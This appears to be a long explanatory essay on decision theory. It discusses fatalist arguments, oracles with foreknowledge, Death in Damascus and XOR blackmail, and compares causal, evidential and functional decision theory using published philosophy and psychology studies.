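The Roman orator Cicero discussed it in 44 BC, in *de Fato* (*On Fate*), using the example of an illness. The Christian theologian Origen later gave the same version. It has three premises:

1. If it is your fate to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is your fate not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
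3. Either it is your fate to recover or it is your fate not to recover.

The conclusion is that there is no point in calling a doctor. The Greeks called this the *argos logos*, or idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would have no reason to do anything. Cicero points out that the argument works just as well without the word "fate", using only the premise that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity. So people who don't believe in fate also need an answer to the argument.

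The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate, answered that some outcomes are fated only together with the acts that lead to them. He granted that some facts are simple, such as the day of Socrates' death, which is fixed whatever Socrates does. But if Laius is going to have a son, Oedipus, it can't be true that he will have him whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Nor can Milo wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. The translation on the Logic Museum website calls such events "condestinate". If a patient is going to recover because a doctor treats her, then the doctor's visit is fated too, and the first premise is false.

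Chrysippus applied a similar idea to real oracles. Cicero reports that he denied that Cypselus's rule over Corinth was inevitable, even though Apollo's oracle had foretold it. Something can be possible even if it never happens, just as a jewel can be breakable even if nobody ever breaks it.

"You will lose $1,000,000" could be true whether the harm is unconditional, like the day of Socrates's death, or depends on refusal, like the birth of Oedipus. If the agent is about to refuse and the oracle punishes refusal, the announcement is true because of what she is about to do.

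### Bombs with a number on them

Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, discusses a version of the fatalist argument that was popular in London during the wartime bombing. People said that a bomb either had your number on it or it didn't. In Dummett's example, the siren sounds and someone sets off for the shelter. A fatalist tells him that either a bomb is going to kill him or it isn't. If it is, his precautions won't work, and if it isn't, he doesn't need them.

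Dummett accepts that the man will either die or survive. He also grants that if the man is going to survive, then he will survive if he stays at home. This is true in a very weak sense of "if", in which any true statement remains true when an "if" clause is added to it. But suppose that the man is going to the shelter. In the same weak sense, it can also be true that he will be killed if he stays at home. The two statements don't conflict, because both are about something he isn't going to do. The fatalist therefore can't conclude from "he will survive if he stays at home", in this sense, that the shelter makes no difference.

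"It will happen" does not imply "it would happen whatever I did", because the first statement covers only the future that actually comes about, not the futures that would have followed from other choices.

Suppose that 1,000 people go to a shelter and 10 of them die there. If all 1,000 had stayed at home, 200 of them would have died. When the siren sounded, "you will survive" was true of 990 people. At most 10 of the 200 died in the shelter, so at least 190 people survived only because they went. An oracle could truthfully have told each of them that they would survive the night, but if they had taken this as a reason to stay in bed, they would have died.

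Dummett mainly wants to know whether the same mistake lies behind the belief that nobody can have a reason to bring about something in the past. This matters for an oracle that started its timer yesterday. He imagines a tribe that sends its young men on a lion hunt. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and take two days to return, and the chief dances for all six days to make them brave. By the fifth day the hunt is over and the men have already been either brave or cowardly, so further dancing seems pointless. But the chief can answer as Dummett answered the fatalist. The chief adds that in years when the dancing stopped after four days, the results were terrible.

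The obvious test is to have him dance after observers have come back and reported that the men were cowards. If he dances and the men really were cowards, the dance doesn't guarantee bravery. If he finds that his legs won't move, then it looks as though the men's cowardice stops him from dancing, and dancing isn't something that he can simply choose to do. But it might also turn out, time after time, that the observers had lied and the men had been brave. Dummett concludes that the chief can't hold on to all of these beliefs:

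- Dancing makes it more likely that the men have been brave.
- He can dance or not, as he chooses.
- He can find out whether the men were brave independently of whether he intends to dance.

Most people would give up one of the first two beliefs. Dummett knows of no argument that would force the chief to do so if he preferred to give up the last.

The agent can apply a similar test to the timer. Suppose she can look at it before choosing, and she resolves to pay if it is running and refuse if it isn't. The oracle started the timer if and only if it predicted that she would refuse, so either prediction will be wrong. It can accurately predict what people like her will do only if it keeps the timer hidden.

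Dummett's argument also shows that an agent who refuses to pay needs a better reason than "the timer is already either running or not", because a fatalist can say much the same about tonight's bombs. Causal decision theorists have a better reason. Her choice has no influence on the timer, whereas going to the shelter influences whether a bomb kills her.

### An oracle that sees the future

According to Cicero, the philosopher Carneades thought that not even Apollo could foretell an event unless its causes were already present in nature. The oracle in Newcomb's problem can meet this condition by studying the agent to work out what she will do. An oracle might instead see the future directly. *Decision and Foreknowledge* (Gallow 2021) uses "foreknowledge" for information about the future that the future events themselves have caused. An oracle could have it by being a time traveller, for instance.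 The agent needn't be sure that this is possible, as long as she takes the possibility seriously.

Gallow quotes a remark that David Lewis made in 1981, that decisions with foreknowledge are "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". Lewis was a committed two-boxer, so this was a worry about his own side. One of Gallow's examples shows why. A ticket costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads. Before the agent decides whether to buy it, an oracle with foreknowledge tells her that the coin will land tails. If she uses the coin's objective chances, as some versions of CDT require, the ticket is worth

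0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25

and she should buy it, although she knows that it will lose.

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, finds a tension in Lewis's views. Lewis thought that an agent's beliefs should normally follow the known chances, but he made an exception for someone with a crystal ball. Price argues that in some decisions, allowing this exception amounts to following EDT. To resolve the tension, he proposes that we count a choice as a cause of an earlier event if the evidence really does connect the two in some supernatural way. CDT and EDT would then agree on one-boxing when the oracle is supernatural enough, and on two-boxing in more realistic cases. Similarly, an agent facing a threat would pay an oracle that started its timer because it saw her refusal, but would refuse one that relied on a psychological profile. Price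 and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, argue that the mere possibility of judging causation this way creates a dilemma for defenders of CDT.

Gallow thinks CDT can deal with the ticket without a new account of causation. Buying the ticket has no effect on how the coin lands, so when the agent asks what would happen if she bought it, she should hold fixed how the coin *actually* lands and not merely its 50 percent chance of landing heads. She knows it lands tails, so buying would lose her $50. This seems right, and it is how people ordinarily talk about bets. Someone who turns down a bet on heads and then sees the coin land heads will say she would have won.

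The same rule has a less comfortable result in another of Gallow's cases. Santa has left a present for the agent and another for her sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent is about to put a decorative sticker on one of them, and an oracle with foreknowledge tells her that the one she will choose contains the toy. Gallow holds that she has no reason to put the sticker on her own present, because the sticker can't move the toy, though it seems obvious that she should. She controls what she will have reason to believe about the presents, but not what is in them, and it is easy to confuse the two.

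To avoid this confusion, Gallow suggests looking at the choice from the position of someone better informed. Suppose the sister has the sticker, she would give $100 for the agent to have the toy, and putting the sticker on the agent's present costs $90. If the agent can see that her own present already contains the toy, she will think her sister is wasting $90. This case is much like that of the friend who can see into box B, and an evidentialist can give the same reply.

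### When "you will survive" is no reason to relax

An agent can also make the opposite mistake of thinking she has no control over an outcome because she already knows what it will be. In Gallow's example, a pauper is about to go into battle. Armour would raise her chance of survival from 10 to 90 percent, but it would cost all her savings. An oracle with foreknowledge tells her that she will survive. Her life is worth 100 to her, and her savings are worth 10.

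If she is certain that the oracle is right, the evidential value of buying armour is 100 and that of not buying it is 110, so EDT favours keeping the money. But if she is going to buy the armour, it is very likely why she will survive. Without it she would probably die, and the oracle would have announced something different.

Under Gallow's version of CDT, the answer depends on what she expects to do. Let b be the probability she gives to buying the armour. The values are then

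Buy: 90 + 10b

Don't buy: 110 − 90b

Buying is better if b is more than 0.2. An agent who expects to buy armour should think that it will save her life, while one who expects to go without it should think that she will survive anyway. Gallow thinks it is a fault in CDT that its advice changes with her expectations, but not a fault that appears only in cases of foreknowledge, since Death in Damascus has the same feature. Gallow thinks she should buy the armour whatever she expects to do.

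EDT's advice to save the money also depends on total confidence in the oracle. Suppose the oracle is right 98 percent of the time, both about people who live and people who die. After hearing that she will survive, she has about an 84 percent chance of surviving without armour and a 99.8 percent chance with it. Buying is now worth 99.8 and not buying 94.5, so a follower of EDT should buy the armour too.

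If a reliable oracle tells an agent under threat that she will come to no harm, she can't conclude that it is safe to keep her $1,000, because she may be about to pay, and the payment may be what keeps her safe.

Announcements about her own choice are even stranger. Suppose she can have either $1 or $100, and the oracle tells her that she will take the $1. Gallow thinks she should obviously take the $100. As she starts to lean that way, she gets evidence that the oracle was wrong or that she has misremembered what it said, so she should trust the announcement less and not hold it fixed while she deliberates.

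The philosopher Reuben Stern takes the other side. In his example, which Gallow discusses, smoking causes cancer by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells the agent that her lungs will blacken. Stern says she may as well enjoy smoking, since she already knows the result. But if only smoking blackens lungs, the oracle has in effect told her that she will smoke. She doesn't know that her lungs would blacken if she refrained. Gallow also shows what can go wrong if she holds the announcement fixed. Suppose she still has the choice between $1 and $100, and the oracle says she will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If this is true whichever she takes, then taking the $1 is just as good as taking the $100, which can't be right.

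### The Yankees and the Red Sox

A betting example published by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in 2008 has the same trap in it, but it is harder to spot. The Yankees win 90 percent of their games against the Red Sox. The agent has to bet on one team, with these payoffs:

| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | 1 | −2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −1 | 2 |

Betting on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2, or 0.7, and betting on the Red Sox is worth −0.7. She should clearly bet on the Yankees. But now an oracle tells her, before she bets, whether she is going to win her bet. The same payoffs can be arranged to match what it tells her:

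| | "You will win" | "You will lose" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | 1 | −2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | 2 | −1 |

Whether the oracle says she will win or lose her bet, EDT favours betting on the Red Sox, since that bet would win her 2 rather than 1, or lose her 1 rather than 2. It does so because she adds the announcement to her beliefs before comparing the bets. Over 100 typical games, an agent who reasons this way wins 10 bets and loses 90, for a total of −70, while someone who ignores the oracle and always bets on the Yankees makes 70.

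Worse, a follower of EDT should be willing to pay to avoid hearing the oracle, even though its information is free and perfectly accurate. She can work out in advance that if she hears it, she will bet on the Red Sox and lose 0.7 on average. If she doesn't, she will bet on the Yankees and gain 0.7 on average, so she should be willing to pay up to 1.4 not to hear it.

This is the same mistake a student makes when she decides not to study because she will either pass or fail. The bettor's chance of winning depends on which team she backs. It is 90 percent if she backs the Yankees and 10 percent if she backs the Red Sox, so she can't hold "I will win" fixed while she switches teams.

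A follower of CDT holds the result of the game fixed instead, since her bet doesn't affect it. Suppose she starts out thinking she is equally likely to make either bet. If the oracle says she will win, there is a 90 percent chance that she will back the Yankees and they will win. If it says she will lose, there is a 90 percent chance that she will back the Red Sox and the Yankees will win. In both cases the Yankees are still 90 percent likely to win, so she should bet on them.

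After "you will win", this conclusion is stable, because the more she leans towards the Yankees, the more likely they are to win. It is unstable after "you will lose", because as she leans towards the Yankees, she has to think they are more likely to lose. Once she is more than a third confident that she will bet on them, the Red Sox look like the better bet. When she then leans far enough towards the Red Sox, the Yankees look better again.

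### What an oracle's word covers

Leong argues in *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds* that the error is assuming the oracle's announcement would still be true if she bet differently. The oracle only has to be right about what actually happens. If it knows that the Yankees will win and that she will back them on hearing "you will win", it can safely tell her so. If she were going to respond by backing the Red Sox, she would lose, so the oracle wouldn't say it.

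What the oracle is able to say therefore depends on how she would react. There are four possible patterns:

| How she bets | True announcement if the Yankees will win | True announcement if the Red Sox will win |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the Yankees | "You will win" | "You will lose" |
| Always on the Red Sox | "You will lose" | "You will win" |
| Red Sox if told "win", Yankees if told "lose" | None | Either |
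| Yankees if told "win", Red Sox if told "lose" | Either | None |

Where the table has "none", she would respond to any announcement by making it false, so an oracle that is never wrong has to stay silent. Where it has "either", the oracle's choice of announcement determines whether she wins or loses.

One reply to Leong's post argued that there is no need to limit what an oracle's word covers, because if something tells the agent that she will win and she then loses, it wasn't an oracle. That premise is true, but the argument for the Red Sox still fails. The agent has to work out what would have happened if she had bet differently, and the oracle's perfect accuracy about her actual bet doesn't settle that.

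In another reply, a commenter pointed out that the agent doesn't know in advance which option she will actually choose, so she doesn't know under which option she can rely on the announcement. The commenter suggested that she assume it is correct under every option she considers. This isn't contradictory, because the announcement will be correct about whichever option she chooses. But the same assumption made the Red Sox bet look better, so the suggestion needs a further rule to stop her from losing money.

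The agent can hold an announcement fixed if the event it predicts doesn't depend on her choice. If the oracle says "the taxi will arrive in one minute", she should get her coat, because the taxi is coming whether she does or not. But "you will get your coat in time for the taxi" is no reason to stay on the sofa, because getting the coat depends on her getting up.

It also matters what makes the announcement true. One commenter replaced the oracle with somebody who promises to fix the game so that the agent wins her bet. She should back the Red Sox, since the fixer will make sure she wins whichever team she backs. An oracle that threatens harm could be a forecaster or a fixer. If it is determined to take $1,000,000 from her whatever she does, she can assume that she would lose the money even if she paid. She can't assume this if it says "you will lose $1,000,000" only because it has foreseen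 her refusal.

The oracle might tell her, "you will lose $1,000,000 whatever you do". If she believes this, she can hold the loss fixed and refuse to pay. But a perfect forecasting record isn't enough to show that the oracle is right about what would have happened if people had chosen differently, because nobody sees those outcomes. Better evidence would be that the oracle harmed similar people equally often whether they paid or refused.

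Leong's argument goes too far in claiming that the principle also undermines two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Leong objects that two-boxers keep the prediction the same when they compare the two choices. They do, but they don't have to assume that the oracle would have been right whichever choice was made. They say that if a one-boxer had taken both boxes, she would have found the million and the oracle would have been wrong about her. That is consistent with an oracle whose predictions are guaranteed to be true only in the actual world.

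### How people treat facts that are settled but unknown

Psychologists have tested whether people act as if they could influence something that is already settled. In *Causal Versus Diagnostic Contingencies* (1984), George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked 38 students to keep an arm in very cold water for as long as they could bear it. The students then rode an exercise bike, and the experimenters told them that people have one of two types of heart, one of which goes with better health and a longer life. Half heard that people with the healthy type can bear cold water for longer after exercise, and half heard that such people can bear it for less time. All the students then put an arm in the water again.

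Of the 38 students, 27 changed their times in the direction they had been told was a sign of a healthy heart, though this couldn't change what kind of heart they had. Only nine admitted trying to change their times, and those who denied it were more likely to conclude that their hearts were healthy.

In the same paper's voting experiment, students imagined an election between two parties with millions of supporters each. They were more willing to vote when told that the result would depend on which party's supporters turned out than when told that it would depend on voters with no party. One vote has the same tiny effect in both cases, but in the first, a supporter who decides to vote has evidence that others like her will vote too.

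Eldar Shafir and Tversky looked at choices that depend on another person in *Thinking Through Uncertainty* (1992). They had 80 students play a series of prisoner's dilemmas on a computer, each time with a different partner. In a typical game, both players got 75 points if they cooperated and 30 if they competed. If only one competed, that player got 85 and the other got 25. Competing was therefore better whatever the other player had done. Sometimes the students knew their partner's choice before making their own, and sometimes they didn't:

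| What the student knew | Students' rate of cooperation |
|---|---|
| The other player had competed | 3% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other player's choice | 37% |

If people compared their options separately for each choice the other player might have made, the cooperation rate among those who didn't know the other player's choice should have been between 3 and 16 percent. Many students evidently competed when they knew the choice, whatever it was, and cooperated when they didn't. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people may act as if their choice could affect the other player's, even though they don't really believe it can.

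They also offered 40 students a version of Newcomb's problem, with $20 in one box and either $250 or nothing in the other. The predictor was a computer program that they said had been right about 85 percent of the time. Sixty-five percent of the students took only the uncertain box. If the students believed what they heard about the program, the evidential value of taking only the uncertain box was $212.50, against $57.50 for taking both, so whether they chose wrongly depends on whether EDT is wrong.

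The cold water experiment is better evidence of a real error, because EDT doesn't support what the students did. If someone keeps her arm in the water because she wants a healthy heart, the extra seconds are evidence of what she wants, not of how healthy her heart is. She can take them as good news only by hiding her motive from herself, which may be why so few students admitted to it.

Deliberately holding on longer breaks the connection between endurance and health, because the state of a person's heart doesn't depend on her reasons for holding on. By contrast, an agent who pays an accurate oracle in order to feel sure that no timer is running still gets strong evidence that none is, because the oracle has predicted what she will actually do, including a payment she makes only for the sake of good news. A follower of EDT can therefore pay without deceiving herself about why.

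## Step three: two cases in which the harm seems to come whatever you choose

An announcement of harm can mistakenly make an agent feel trapped or seem to offer her a way out. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent will very probably die whichever city she chooses, but only because Death has foreseen her choice. In XOR blackmail, a small payment looks like a reliable way to avoid a ruinous termite infestation, but the termites were either there or not before anyone asked for money.

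### Death's appointment book

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1978) tell of a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says "I am coming for you tomorrow". That night the terrified man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) notes that Somerset Maugham used a version of the story in a 1933 play, and that other versions go back to the ninth century or earlier.

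Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision problem by adding that Death works from an appointment book. Death fills it in weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions, and a person dies if and only if the book names the city he is in on the appointed day. The man knows all this and must decide whether to stay or go.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) value survival at $1,000 and set the cost of the journey at $1. Their Death never makes mistakes, but suppose here that he is right about 99 percent of those who stay and 99 percent of those who flee. Suppose also that he gives everybody the same warning, so hearing it gives no evidence about which city is in the book.

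| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 999 | −1 |

A follower of EDT lets the location of Death vary with her choice:

Stay: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

Flee: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 999 = 9

She should stay. Death is 99 percent likely to find her in either city, so the harm difference is zero and fleeing wastes a dollar. If Death were right about only 95 percent of those who flee, she should flee, because fleeing would lower her chance of dying by four percentage points and be worth 49.

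FDT also gives 10 and 9, because the agent treats Death's prediction as depending on the output of her decision procedure. Levinstein and Soares say that Death needn't have a copy of her mind. He could look her up in the book, as long as its entry depends on her decision. But they also describe a predictor in Newcomb's problem who goes only by eye colour. If Death wrote "Damascus" for every blue-eyed person because 99 percent of them stay there, his entry for a blue-eyed FDT agent wouldn't depend on her reasoning, so she should flee.

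### Why CDT keeps changing its advice

A follower of CDT holds Death's location fixed, since her choice can't influence an entry made weeks ago. Let q be her probability that Death is in Damascus. Her options are then worth

Stay: 1,000 × (1 − q)

Flee: 1,000 × q − 1

Fleeing is better if q is more than 0.5005. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is dominant, neither option here is dominant, so she needs a value for q. Her only evidence about q is what she expects to do.

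| Her probability of fleeing | Her probability that Death is in Damascus | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 10 | 989 |
| 10% | 89.2% | 108 | 891 |
| 49.95% | 50.05% | 499.5 | 499.5 |
| 90% | 10.8% | 892 | 107 |
| 100% | 1% | 990 | 9 |

If she starts out expecting to stay, fleeing looks far better. But once she decides to flee, she realises that Death has probably foreseen this, and now thinks that he is in Aleppo and she should stay. If she then decides to stay, she realises that he has probably foreseen that too, and fleeing looks better again.

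Arntzenius (2007) considers this a real defect in CDT. His principle in *No Regrets* is that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. He illustrates the problem with an example from Andy Egan. Johnny has a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, because he would die too. Not pressing is worth 0. Johnny thinks there is a 1 percent chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing has a causal expected utility of 8.9. But he also thinks that anyone who presses the button is 90 percent likely to be a psychopath. Once he is sure that he will press it, the value of pressing falls to −89.

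### Three ways to repair it

Arntzenius, drawing on work by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, proposes changing one's mind gradually. When Johnny sees that pressing looks better, he should become only somewhat more confident that he will press. He then revises his opinion of himself, recalculates, and repeats until his beliefs stop changing. They settle when he thinks he is about 10 percent likely to press, which makes pressing and not pressing equally good. In Death in Damascus, the agent's beliefs settle at the middle row of the table. Such an equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many acts and states, and if small changes in the agent's beliefs never make her revised beliefs jump.

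On this view, an ideally rational agent would have the equilibrium beliefs all along. But knowing that she should be 49.95 percent confident of fleeing doesn't tell her whether to flee. Arntzenius accepts that his theory evaluates her beliefs about her acts and not the acts themselves, and calls this "odd, to say the least". *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer 2015) argues that in many cases the proposal also relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility.

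The philosopher James Joyce reaches the same equilibrium by a different argument, which Plommer tentatively prefers. Joyce holds that an agent must use all the relevant information she can get without giving anything up. Each time she compares the cities, she learns something about what she is likely to do, and therefore about where Death is. She isn't ready to choose until she has taken all this into account. By then the cities look equally good, and she may go to either.

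Armendt thinks that CDT needs no repair. Its recommendation at each moment is right for the beliefs the agent has then, and it changes as her beliefs change, just as an adviser might change his mind as news comes in. If she has to act before her beliefs settle, she should do what looks best at the time. If she has time to see where her deliberation is heading, she can skip the calculations and just pick a city. This is a sensible way to stop dithering, and Armendt is right that continuing to deliberate can itself leave her worse off.

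None of these proposals rules out paying to flee. Levinstein and Soares object that the agent may spend a dollar to die in Aleppo when she could have died in Damascus and kept the dollar. That loss is small, but an agent in equilibrium can lose more in other cases. If Johnny's behaviour matches his beliefs, he presses the button about a tenth of the time and gets −89 on average when he does. His overall average is therefore about −9, though he would get 0 for certain by never pressing.

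Reaching an equilibrium may also be dangerous in some cases. Schwarz imagines that Death predicts correctly only 60 percent of the time, but his sister will kill anyone who ends up unsure what to do. It seems better to just pick one of the cities, though neither would look best once the agent had decided on it. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, thinks that risk aversion makes some unstable cases less troubling, including Egan's button, but considers the general problem unsolved.

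### A coin that Death cannot predict

In 2014 the philosopher Arif Ahmed added a merchant to the story. For a small fee, the merchant will toss a coin to decide which city the agent goes to. Death can predict whether she will accept the offer, but not how the coin will land.

Levinstein and Soares set the fee at $1 and make the journey free. The coin gives her a 50 percent chance of survival, so EDT and FDT value the toss at 499 after the fee, while each city is worth only 10 if she chooses it herself. She should buy the toss at any price below $490.

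Under CDT she can't prefer the coin even at $1. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* reproduces Ahmed's proof. With free travel, staying is worth 1,000 × (1 − q) and going to Aleppo is worth 1,000 × q. These add up to 1,000, so whatever q is, at least one of them is worth 500 or more, while the coin is worth 499. She always thinks she could pick one of the cities without the coin and have at least an even chance of living, although 99 percent of the people who pick a city that way die there.

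Schwarz's reply, *Dicing with death*, asks what happens when a follower of CDT can't make up her mind. Something has to break the tie, and Ahmed's argument assumes that Death can predict what this will be. If he can't, her indecision protects her as well as a coin would, and it costs nothing. Schwarz works through the possibilities, shown here for a Death who never errs about anything he can predict:

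| What Death can predict | Average result under CDT | Average result under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 500 | 499 |
| The coin but not the tie-break | 500 | 0 |
| The tie-break but not the coin | 0 | 499 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

So CDT does worse only if Death can predict the tie-break but not the coin. Even then, Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends staying undecided. An agent who knows that indecision means certain death will see any definite choice as an improvement. But if she settles on a city, the other city looks better, and if she settles on the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks just as safe and saves her the fee. CDT then has no stable recommendation. Schwarz finds this "a little awkward" and suggests that decision theory may give no answer here, or may need a further rule for choosing between unstable options. The coin would score best under one natural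 rule.

Schwarz also tries to weaken the intuition in favour of the coin by supposing that the agent must give up her arms to use it. If she is nearly certain to accept this trade, then Death is equally likely to be in either city, so she could go straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and keep her arms. This is persuasive if Death's location stays fixed when she changes her mind. But Ahmed's supporters will say that people who change their minds and go straight to Aleppo find Death there.

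Lu objects instead that Death's powers need an explanation. It is odd that he can foresee every decision but not a coin toss, and Lu argues that the case for buying the toss becomes less clear once we explain this. But one explanation seems unproblematic, which is that her decision may follow from existing facts about her, while the result of a truly random toss doesn't follow from anything.

### Dying on Olympus

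Levinstein and Soares describe another variant, which doesn't depend on ties or coins. The agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Anyone who dies on Olympus gets to talk to the gods, which she values at $1,501, so dying there leaves her $500 ahead. If she survives there, she ends up $1 behind, because her life is worth $1,000 and the climb costs $1,001.

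| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, each city is better than Olympus. Followers of CDT therefore never climb it, and if Death is a perfect predictor, they get 0. Followers of EDT and FDT climb it and get 500.

Levinstein and Soares regard this case as a more general counterexample than the coin, because an equilibrium can't make a dominated option acceptable. It is less likely to persuade a convinced two-boxer, who has already rejected a dominated option that usually pays better. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, though, a follower of CDT can be sure of getting nothing here and still be unwilling to take the $500.

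### The termite letter

In the second of these problems CDT gives steady advice, and EDT is the theory in difficulty. "XOR" is the logician's name for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Levinstein and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites. If it does, the damage will cost her $1,000,000. An accurate predictor, greedy but strictly honest, finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what she would do on receiving a certain letter. The letter says that exactly one of these things is true:

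- She has no termites, and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- She has termites, and she will not pay.

The predictor sends it only if this is so. Unlike the sender in "mechanical blackmail", he never threatens to do any harm himself. If his predictions are perfect, there are four possible worlds:

| | She has termites | She has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay on receiving the letter | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
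| She would refuse on receiving the letter | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

If she gets the letter, only two of these worlds remain possible. In one she pays $1,000 and has no termites, and in the other she refuses and has them. Paying is much better news, so a follower of EDT pays. She calculates a harm difference of 1, the highest possible value.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. Suppose 1 percent of houses have termites, and he is right 99 percent of the time about what people will do. Someone who gets the letter and pays has about one chance in 10,000 of having termites, while someone who gets it and refuses has an even chance. The expected loss is about $1,100 from paying and $500,000 from refusing.

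Suppose 1,000 homeowners would pay and 1,000 would refuse, and the predictor is again perfect. Ten houses in each group have termites, since a homeowner's willingness to pay doesn't affect whether the house has them.

| | Houses with termites | Letters received | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 who would pay | 10 | 990 | $10,990,000 |
| 1,000 who would refuse | 10 | 10 | $10,000,000 |

The payers have termites exactly as often as the refusers, because willingness to pay affects only who gets the letters. Each payer without termites also loses $1,000, which comes to $990,000 for the group.

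A follower of CDT refuses because paying can't remove termites. Whether or not they are in the house, she is $1,000 better off keeping her money. As she becomes surer that she will refuse, she may think termites more likely, but unlike in Damascus, this never gives her a reason to change her mind.

A follower of FDT also refuses, although she thinks that more depends on her decision. If her procedure returned "pay", the predictor would foresee it, which could change whether she got the letter but not whether she had termites. With t as the probability of termites, Levinstein and Soares calculate the expected loss as $1,001,000 × t + $1,000 × (1 − t) for paying and $1,000,000 × t for refusing. Their formula for paying slightly overstates the cost, because a payer with termites never gets a letter from a perfect predictor and so never pays the $1,000. With that corrected, a payer's expected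 loss is still $1,000 × (1 − t) more than a refuser's, so refusing is better.

### Managing the news

In 1981 David Lewis, the two-boxer who worried about foreknowledge, accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news" in Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think the charge is correct but that Lewis chose the wrong case. FDT also recommends one-boxing, but not because it is good news. They think XOR blackmail supports the charge, and they offer another case that they consider stronger because it doesn't need an exotic predictor.

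John's captors have secretly tossed a fair coin. They will release him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before he finds out, he goes through two rounds in a cell, and a light flashes in each. After tails it is red 90 percent of the time and green 10 percent, and after heads it is the other way round. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light to be red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory. John is sure that he makes the same choice every time he sees red, and he is looking at a red light now.

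If he doesn't pay, the red light is good evidence, and he should be 90 percent confident that he faces torture. If he does pay, the light is weaker evidence, because it may be the result of his having paid in an earlier round. In the version for which Isaacs and Levinstein give full calculations, his probability of torture falls to about 86.7 percent. That reduction is worth much more than a dollar to him, so according to EDT he should pay. But the coin has already landed, and people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't.

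Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns people the day before they get a migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends warnings at random. Each warning would be less alarming, but customers would have just as many migraines. EDT wouldn't recommend signing up for the false warnings. But a customer who had just received a warning would be glad to learn that she had signed up. John likewise pays now to have evidence that he paid before.

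In this case, the one-boxers' argument from wealth also counts against EDT. Paying the dollar doesn't put John in a group that does better, and if everyone paid, they would only be poorer.

### What a defender of EDT can say

Comparing the people who receive a termite letter makes paying look effective when it isn't, because the letter goes only to payers whose houses are sound and refusers whose houses aren't. Among these recipients, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. A defender might cite this difference, repeating the argument from wealth. The arithmetic is as correct as it was for Newcomb's problem, but in that problem everyone gets to choose between the boxes, whereas here the letter's recipients are selected partly by whether they pay.

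Isaacs and Levinstein discuss several other replies, including Ahmed's argument that a theory is like an ostrich only if it recommends tampering with one's own beliefs, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend the pill. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they think John's payment is foolish whatever one calls it.

John's case also has a possible technical solution. Some philosophers hold that seeing red should tell him only that he sees red at least once. His probability of torture is then about 84 percent whether he pays or not, and he keeps his dollar. But this reply works only if John could have exactly the same experience twice. Isaacs and Levinstein rule that out by making one of the two lights bright and the other dim, in random order. The figure of 86.7 percent comes from this version.

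**The tickle defence.** In the smoking case, an agent who notices her desire to smoke already has the evidence that smoking would give her. Levinstein and Soares say that this defence doesn't help with the termite letter. That seems correct if the predictor is always right, because the letter links the termites to what she does, not to a desire she could notice first. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* defends a version for Newcomb's problem, in which the agent learns about her own beliefs and desires by deliberating. Something similar might work against a fallible predictor who goes by inclinations she can detect. If she knows she is inclined to refuse, she can already conclude from the letter that she probably has termites, and paying wouldn't change that conclusion.

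**Ratifiability.** One could require that an act still look best on the assumption that the agent has decided on it. Paying fails this test, because an agent who has decided to pay should conclude that she has no termites, and she would then rather keep her $1,000. Refusing passes, because an agent who has decided to refuse should conclude that she has termites, and paying would only add to her losses. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that this requirement would probably change EDT's verdict about John too, but they distrust it because it sometimes rules out every option. In Death in Damascus, for example, an agent who has decided on either city would rather be in the other.

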